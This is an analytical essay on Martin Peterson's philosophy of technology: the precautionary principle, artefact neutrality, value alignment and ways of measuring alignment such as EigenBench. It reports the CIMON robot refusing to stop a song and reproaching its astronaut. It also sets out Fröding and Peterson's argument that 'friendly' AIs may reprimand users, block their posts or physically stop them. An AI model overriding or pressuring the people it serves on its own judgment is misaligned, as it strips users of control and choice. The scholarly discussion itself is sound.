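Shrader-Frechette also thought that the descriptions of the cases steered people towards one principle. The book's case about phasing out nuclear power in Germany mentions the Fukushima meltdowns and nuclear power's share of German electricity, and most respondents chose precaution. The description leaves out subsidies, the legal limits on what the industry must pay after an accident, and public opposition, any of which might have led people to choose cost-benefit, fairness or autonomy. The study with Verheyen has the same problem. The question in its case about fracking in Denton, Texas, is whether it was right to restrict the property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom", which are almost exactly the words of the autonomy principle. Most students chose autonomy, as one would expect from this wording.

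Both reviewers asked why there should be these five principles. According to the book, they are necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing ethical issues about technology. Lokhorst found no proof of this and pointed out that four or six principles would divide the map just as well. Shrader-Frechette objected that the list omits informed consent, which is central to medical ethics and, in her view, just as important when companies and governments expose the public to risk. Peterson allows that the list could be revised if someone finds cases that the five principles cannot plausibly handle. This makes the list more reasonable but weakens the claim that it is sufficient.

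She also objected to the book's view that when principles conflict, every option is somewhat wrong. She argued that this could make halting climate change and not halting it both somewhat wrong merely because the fossil fuel industry appeals to one principle and climate scientists to others. This objection is a little unfair to the method, since an industry's appeal to the cost-benefit principle does not put the case in that principle's region. But if people's similarity judgments determine the regions, widespread mistakes about the facts could put it there.

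### A precautionary principle that is not a decision rule

Peterson seems to contradict himself most obviously on the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that versions of it have appeared in international treaties since the 1980s. Under these versions, people should take measures against a possible health or environmental catastrophe even before science has fully established cause and effect. Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent, and a year later he published *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), but in 2017 he included it among his five principles.

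Peterson's 2006 argument concerns a precautionary rule for choosing between acts by their risk of catastrophe. Suppose one power plant is slightly more likely than another to cause a disaster but produces much cheaper electricity. The rule favours the safer plant, however small the difference in risk. Another of Peterson's premises, the Archimedean condition, implies roughly that the cheaper electricity can make up for a small enough difference in risk. He proved that the rule, the condition and two further premises cannot all be true.

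Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, replied that a supporter of precaution has no reason to accept the Archimedean condition. On his reading, the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. This seems right, and Peterson himself had acknowledged that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem also gave an example in which the rule's verdict depends on how one describes the decision problem. Peterson thought one description was better but, according to Boyer-Kassem, did not explain why. Philosophers still disagree about the theorem. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) cites one who found it convincing and notes that others did not.

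In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, published in the same year as the book, Peterson (2017) kept to his conclusion but restricted it to the principle "as a decision rule". He had argued since 2007 that the principle makes more sense as a guide to what to believe. One of his belief-guiding principles, which he calls the ecumenical principle, concerns disagreement among experts, as INCET's *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* notes. In the book, Peterson also recommends that a precautionary assessment assume a drug's harms affect people at random if there is no practical way to find out who will be harmed. Shrader-Frechette thought this dangerous, because epidemiologists have long known that children, old people and people with weak immune systems are more vulnerable.

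This distinction does not explain everything, because the principle on Peterson's list is about acts. Shea counts four versions of the principle in the book, three about beliefs and one about acts. He reports that Peterson understands precaution in much the same way as the "filters" he uses to make cost-benefit analysis respect moral constraints. A filter changes the description of a case or removes some of the available acts before anyone compares costs and benefits. This makes it a transformative decision rule, and Peterson listed the precautionary principle among such rules in 2003. A filter that removes acts that lack reasonable safeguards need not rank the remaining acts by their risk of catastrophe, so the 2006 theorem probably does not apply to it.

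The escape depends on the word "reasonable". Shrader-Frechette complained that such words, like "significant" in the sustainability principle and "unfair" in the fairness principle, leave the difficult question unanswered. To decide which safeguards are reasonable, an engineer presumably has to compare their cost with the size of the threat, which is the kind of balancing Peterson wanted to avoid. Shea similarly thought that the need to weigh competing considerations kept coming back in new forms throughout the book, including disagreements about which paradigm case is most similar.

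### Professional codes and the Australia II case

Peterson's textbook, *Ethics for Engineers* (2019, second edition 2025), is more conventional. It covers the main ethical theories, professional codes of ethics and case studies, and includes about a hundred review questions. Its topics include whistle-blowing, bribes, conflicts of interest and the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

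He also starts from professional codes in his study of the yacht Australia II. In 1983 it became the first non-American yacht to win the America's Cup, helped by a new kind of keel with small wings. The rules required the designer to come from the country the boat represented, and a patent application named the Australian Ben Lexcen as the keel's sole inventor. In *Australia II* (2024), written with Peterson, the Dutch engineer Peter van Oossanen says that he designed the keel with help from the aerodynamicist Joop Slooff. Peterson wrote the ethical analysis.

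Peterson applies the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers and that of KIVI, the Dutch engineering society. The codes differ on whether van Oossanen and Slooff had to do something about the false application. The American code requires engineers to act only when other engineers break it, but lawyers had submitted the application. The Dutch code requires a reasonable effort to correct misrepresentation by anyone. The American code also forbids all public lies, while he finds that the Dutch code does not.

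Peterson settles both conflicts in favour of the Dutch code, using the geometric method but without surveys or a map. A footballer who notices an undetected handball need not report it, but a researcher who knows of a plagiarised paper normally must. Peterson finds the patent application more like the plagiarism, so he concludes that the two engineers had a duty to notify the patent office, though not a very strong one. Footballers may also mislead the press about their expectations for a match, but nobody may lie to the public about what a piece of equipment is made of. He finds the team's lies about who designed the keel more like the footballers' lies, and therefore permissible.

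Lokhorst's question about how the cases are similar also applies to the second comparison. Peterson points out that the team lied about a person, not about materials. But the designer's nationality determined whether the boat could compete, and Peterson accepts that the truth would have disqualified it. In that respect the lie is more like one about illegal equipment. Earlier in the analysis he also found that the team's false public statements broke the Dutch code as well as the American one, so it is unclear how siding with the Dutch code could excuse them.

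## From engineering ethics to the values of machines

### Neutral tools and value-laden algorithms

Professional codes like the ones Peterson applies to the Australia II case place duties on engineers, not on the things they make. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues instead that moral agency is spread over people and their technologies, because technologies shape what people perceive and do. For example, a fountain pen makes a writer work slowly and think each sentence over, whereas a word processor makes it easy to change individual words afterwards. Verbeek calls this influence a form of intentionality.

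In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2010), Peterson and Andreas Spahn, a colleague at Eindhoven, accepted that technologies influence people but denied that the technologies have intentions. A man-made path through an Alpine valley also steers the people who use it, but it is not an agent. They also rejected a milder view, held by Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, that a new technology can make a situation morally better just by giving people a good option they lacked before. In their view, inventing a safe, clean source of energy would not make a situation morally better if it were certain that nobody would ever use it.

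They call their own position the Weak Neutrality Thesis, where "neutral" means little more than "not an agent". It holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never bear responsibility, but can affect which acts are right. A terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase kills ten million people if there is an atomic bomb inside, and may harm nobody if the suitcase is empty.

This leaves a lot of room for values in technology, as Peterson showed in "Is there an ethics of algorithms?" (2011), written with Felicitas Kraemer and Kees van Overveld. They call an algorithm essentially value-laden if designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently, everything else being equal. Alphabetizing words is not value-laden in this sense, because there is only one correct output. But a program that estimates the volume of blood in a heart from a scan is value-laden,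 because its designer has to choose a threshold. The program counts the pixels lighter than the threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller volume, and because the border between blood and muscle is blurred, the image doesn't show which threshold is correct. In borderline cases the choice affects whether the program raises a false alarm or misses a disease, so the designer has to decide which is worse.

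Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson wanted designers to leave such choices to the user where possible, and otherwise to make their assumptions easy to see. A doctor would usually prefer a false alarm to a missed disease, while a scientist collecting statistics would usually prefer the opposite. Leaving the choice to the user is sensible for a scan, but works less well when that choice endangers other people. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager announced that self-driving cars should always put their occupants first, and many buyers would presumably choose that setting at the expense of pedestrians.

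The two Eindhoven papers are compatible, since the value judgment in an algorithm comes from its designer. But the second comes close to Langdon Winner's view, which Peterson opposes, that artefacts embody their designers' moral and political values because people design them intentionally. A value-laden algorithm seems to embody its designer's values in this way. According to Oxford University Press' *The Ethics of Artifacts*, Peterson contrasts Winner's view with the common-sense view that artefacts are neutral in his engineering ethics textbook.

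Peterson has nevertheless kept to neutrality, even for nuclear weapons. In the title of a 2026 article, he calls them morally neutral and holds people fully responsible for using them. A nuclear weapon looks value-laden by the definition in the algorithms paper, because two engineers who disagree about killing civilians would have reason to design it differently. It can still be neutral in the thin sense of the Weak Neutrality Thesis. The claim about full responsibility goes further than that thesis, because even if a weapon is never responsible for what it does, it does not follow that some person always is.

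He takes a similar view of AI. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, published in October 2025, he says that AI cannot be a moral agent and that its developers or users are to blame for any harm. He expects AI drones to become "incredibly sophisticated killer machines" soon, and thinks that whoever controls the best ones will win the next war.

This needs a new argument, because Peterson and Spahn wrote about bridges, word processors and bombs, none of which learns. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises the reasoning of Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. They count software as an agent if it interacts with its environment, changes its own state and can alter the rules by which it does so. They call such software a moral agent because it can also cause good or evil. The Alpine path has none of these abilities, so it is not a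 counterexample.

Peterson's reason in 2025 is that AI lacks free will. He says it can reach the same decisions as a person, but the causal history of those decisions is different. The histories do differ, but many philosophers think that people are free even though their decisions have causes, so he would have to say which difference in the causes matters. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* offers a more definite criterion for a similar conclusion. It ties moral agency to intentional action, accountability and an understanding of norms, and describes AI as acting on authority that people have delegated. Researchers can then investigate whether a given system understands norms, and the answer could change as systems improve.

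### Alignment without a utility function

If machines are tools, people have to decide which values to build into them. Peterson turned to this in "The value alignment problem: a geometric approach", published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. He took the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked at Davos in 2015 how to build autonomous systems with values "aligned with those of the human race". Peterson's argument runs roughly as follows:

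1. Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars should act in line with human values.
2. Engineers can achieve this in a moderate form, which he calls the moderate value alignment thesis, without deciding which ethical theory is correct.
3. The methods that computer scientists use rely on a utility function, and it is hard to specify one in advance that captures morality.
4. A machine can instead compare a new situation with paradigm cases and follow the principle that applies to the most similar one.
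5. The geometric method is therefore an improvement on the existing ones.

One argument for the third premise is that some moral views do not fit any ordinary utility function. Suppose a life is infinitely more important than a small convenience. If a convenience is worth 1, a life is worth a million and utilities add up, then 1,000,001 conveniences outweigh a life. Raising the value of a life only raises the number of conveniences required. An ordinary utility function also cannot represent a circular ranking, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Peterson suggested in 2013 that allowing infinite utilities might solve some of these problems, but they would not make the function any easier to write.

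Peterson concedes that some utility function might reproduce every verdict of his own method. He calls the question open but irrelevant, because the engineer would not need to know the function. This is a fair reply, since a cyclist can likewise keep her balance without solving the equations that describe it.

But when a new case falls under the cost-benefit principle, the machine still has to assign numerical values to the consequences of every alternative, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The method avoids this task only when a case falls under one of Peterson's other four principles.

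The machine must also find out which paradigm a new case resembles. Peterson's maps rest on people's ratings, which a car cannot collect while driving, so it would need a model that predicts how similar people would find the new case to the old ones. Engineers would have to train this model on human judgments, and it could be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just as a learned utility function could. Russell and his colleagues had already proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, so nobody has to write a complete utility function for them in advance either.

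Developers of language models now routinely do without a handwritten utility function. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the second model. Another AI system can make the comparisons instead, often using written principles. Levine (2026) notes in *Measuring AI Values* that Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document of such principles, called a constitution. He complains that the constitution's emphasis on helpfulness to users serves the company's interests and not humanity's.

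Peterson's second premise has held up well, since a company can train a model on written principles without first choosing between utilitarianism and a theory of duty. But his claim that the geometric method has a special advantage is now hard to defend, because rival methods also do without a handwritten utility function.

His doubts about representing morality by a single number still apply in a different form. The developer does not write the function, but the second model still gives each answer a score. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and concluded that researchers often reduce value alignment to maximising utility. Most of the papers do not define values and use preferences instead. This raises objections familiar from the study of well-being, since people can be misinformed and, as IEAI (2026) points out, may adapt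 their preferences to constrained circumstances. Levine objects to any single weighted score, because it fixes the rate at which one value can be traded for another. This is close to Peterson's older argument that the moral aspects of an act do not merge into one.

These objections do not show that maps of moral similarity would do better. A misinformed person can misjudge which cases are alike, and Peterson admits in the 2019 article that the majority may be wrong. His more recent advice is also in some tension with the use of paradigm cases, which was attractive partly because people could sort new cases without first agreeing on definitions. In the Texas A&M interview he says that people cannot get AI to do what they want unless they define terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "safety" very clearly. The review by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that researchers need this advice.

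### Machines that behave like friends

Barbro Fröding and Peterson chose a different starting point in "Friendly AI" (2021). Peterson had co-supervised Fröding's doctorate at KTH, and in 2012 the two had argued that virtual friendship is not genuine friendship. "Friendly AI" opens with CIMON, a talking robot tested on the International Space Station in 2018. When the German astronaut Alexander Gerst asked it to stop playing his favourite song, it kept playing, accused him of being mean and asked whether he didn't like being there with it.

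Fröding and Peterson want social AI to be friendlier than that, but they also object to machines that are too submissive. They recommend "as-if friendship", in which a system imitates enough aspects of real friendship, such as helpfulness and wishing the user well. It would not be a real friend, because real friendship is mutual and they thought that near-future AI could not reciprocate. They distinguish three kinds of system:

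- Slave AIs obey the user as if they were owned.
- Utility AIs act for the common good, for example by pointing out to a driver on a rainy morning that the bus would be faster and cheaper.
- Social AIs act as the user's friends, and may contradict or reprimand the user. One might flag a lie that the user is about to post online and explain why lying is wrong.

Fröding and Peterson's case against slave AIs concerns only the effects on people. Someone surrounded by obedient machines gets little practice in the virtues, and may start to treat people the way they treat the machines. For example, a customer used to ordering machines about may be rude to an airline's representative in an online chat, mistaking the representative for a machine. Fröding and Peterson acknowledge that the argument depends on an empirical assumption, which they support by comparing it to the effects of violent films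 and video games.

It is less clear how far a friendly machine should go. They write that it need not confront a user about an addiction, though a real friend would, but that it should stop a drunk user from driving, even if this causes slight physical harm. For this reason, they reject Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may never injure a human being. They answer the worry that such machines threaten privacy and autonomy by saying that nearly every technology can cause harm if misused. This answer overlooks that a machine that blocks a user's post restricts the user's freedom even when it works as intended.

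*Problems with "Friendly AI"* (2021), a reply in the same journal, accepts the goal but disputes parts of the reasoning. A more general difficulty is that Fröding and Peterson would train machines on examples of human behaviour that people have judged virtuous. They call this "virtue alignment" and prefer it to value alignment because it requires neither a complete list of values nor a utility function. *Virtues for AI* argues that AI systems are so unlike people that they need virtues of their own. Fröding and Peterson partly allow for this by saying that a friendly machine would do monotonous work that nobody would ask of a friend. But in such cases the machine has no human example to copy, so its designers would have to decide what friendliness requires.

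### Measuring alignment

Whichever approach developers choose, they need a way to tell how well it has worked. In "How to measure value alignment in AI" (online 2023, print 2024), Peterson and Gärdenfors represent values and norms as regions in a space of similarity, as in the geometric method, and estimate alignment by comparing these regions.

There is more than one way to compare regions numerically. The simplified example below does not use the formulas in their article. It places cases on a line from 0 to 10 according to how uncertain the possible harm is. The cost-benefit principle and the precautionary principle each have one paradigm case, and the border between their regions lies halfway between the two cases.

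| | Cost-benefit paradigm | Precaution paradigm | Border | Average shift from people's paradigms | Share of the line classified as people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 8 | 5 | | |
| System A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 90% |
| System B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100% |

System A is better aligned when measured by the distance between paradigms, and System B when measured by the share of the line on which the system agrees with people. For a machine that only has to pick the right principle, agreement seems to matter more. But the figure of 90 per cent assumes that cases are spread evenly along the line. If 40 per cent of the cases System A meets lie between 5 and 6, it agrees with people only 60 per cent of the time. Neither number reflects how much harm a wrong classification would do.

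To draw such maps from data, researchers need similarity ratings of the same cases from people and from the machine, and language models can supply such ratings. The scaling technique leaves the rotation and size of each map arbitrary, so researchers have to fit one map onto the other before they measure any distances.

The human map is harder to interpret. Only 9 per cent of the students in the study with Verheyen made the most popular choice in all ten cases. A machine that always made the most popular choice would therefore match the group better than 91 per cent of its members did. Its high score would hide the disagreement among the people it was supposed to be aligned with. A high score would also not guarantee good behaviour, because a system can classify a case correctly and then ignore the principle.

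Peterson returned to the subject in "Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem" (2025), whose title refers to technology in general rather than only AI. In the October 2025 interview with Texas A&M University, he described a "scorecard" that would help determine whether one AI system is better aligned with moral values than another. He argues that society needs such comparisons to make informed choices about which technologies to adopt.

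Scoring two systems on several values may not show which is better aligned. If one does better on fairness and the other on safety, someone has to weigh the two values, and under Peterson's own moral theory a correct set of weights does not always exist. He could leave the scores separate and let buyers and regulators judge. That would be consistent with his 2011 advice to leave value judgments to users, but it would answer his question about which system is better aligned only when one is at least as good as the other on every value.

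The mathematician Lionel Levine and four colleagues have built EigenBench, a working method for comparing the values of language models, which he presents in *Measuring AI Values*. The method starts from a written constitution that describes the values to test for, such as kindness. Several models respond to the same scenarios without seeing the constitution. The models then use it to compare one another's responses two at a time, without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure calculates from these judgments how much each judge trusts each model, and gives more weight to judges that are trusted more.

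Suppose two models each divide one unit of trust between themselves and the other. Model 1 assigns 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to Model 2, while Model 2 assigns 0.8 to Model 1 and 0.2 to itself. A plain average would give Model 1 a score of 0.7. EigenBench instead weights each model's ratings by that model's own score, so Model 1's score t must satisfy t = 0.6t + 0.8(1 − t), which gives t = 2/3. This is lower than the plain average because Model 2, which gave Model 1 the higher rating, has less weight as a judge.

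The weighting assumes that a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness. Levine tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, where the models judged one another's answers without knowing which were correct. The method's ranking of 15 models was close to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that the method works for questions of fact, but people who know more science are usually better judges of scientific answers, while kinder people may not be better judges of kindness. He also found that human judges differed from the models no more than the models differed from one another.

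EigenBench needs far less human input than Peterson's approach, and it evaluates what models write in response to a scenario instead of how they sort cases. But its scores are relative, so the best model in a group could still be unkind, whereas a distance from a human map has a fixed zero point. EigenBench also leaves open whose values to use, since anyone can supply a constitution and the ranking changes with it. Peterson's maps at least begin with evidence of what people think.

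Any published scorecard would give companies a reason to train for the test, and Levine warns that optimising measurable traits may come at the expense of others. His results also raise a practical problem for comparing systems by name. When he gave five models five different personas, the persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the scores and the underlying model for 21 per cent. A scorecard would therefore have to specify the instructions given to each system as well as the model.
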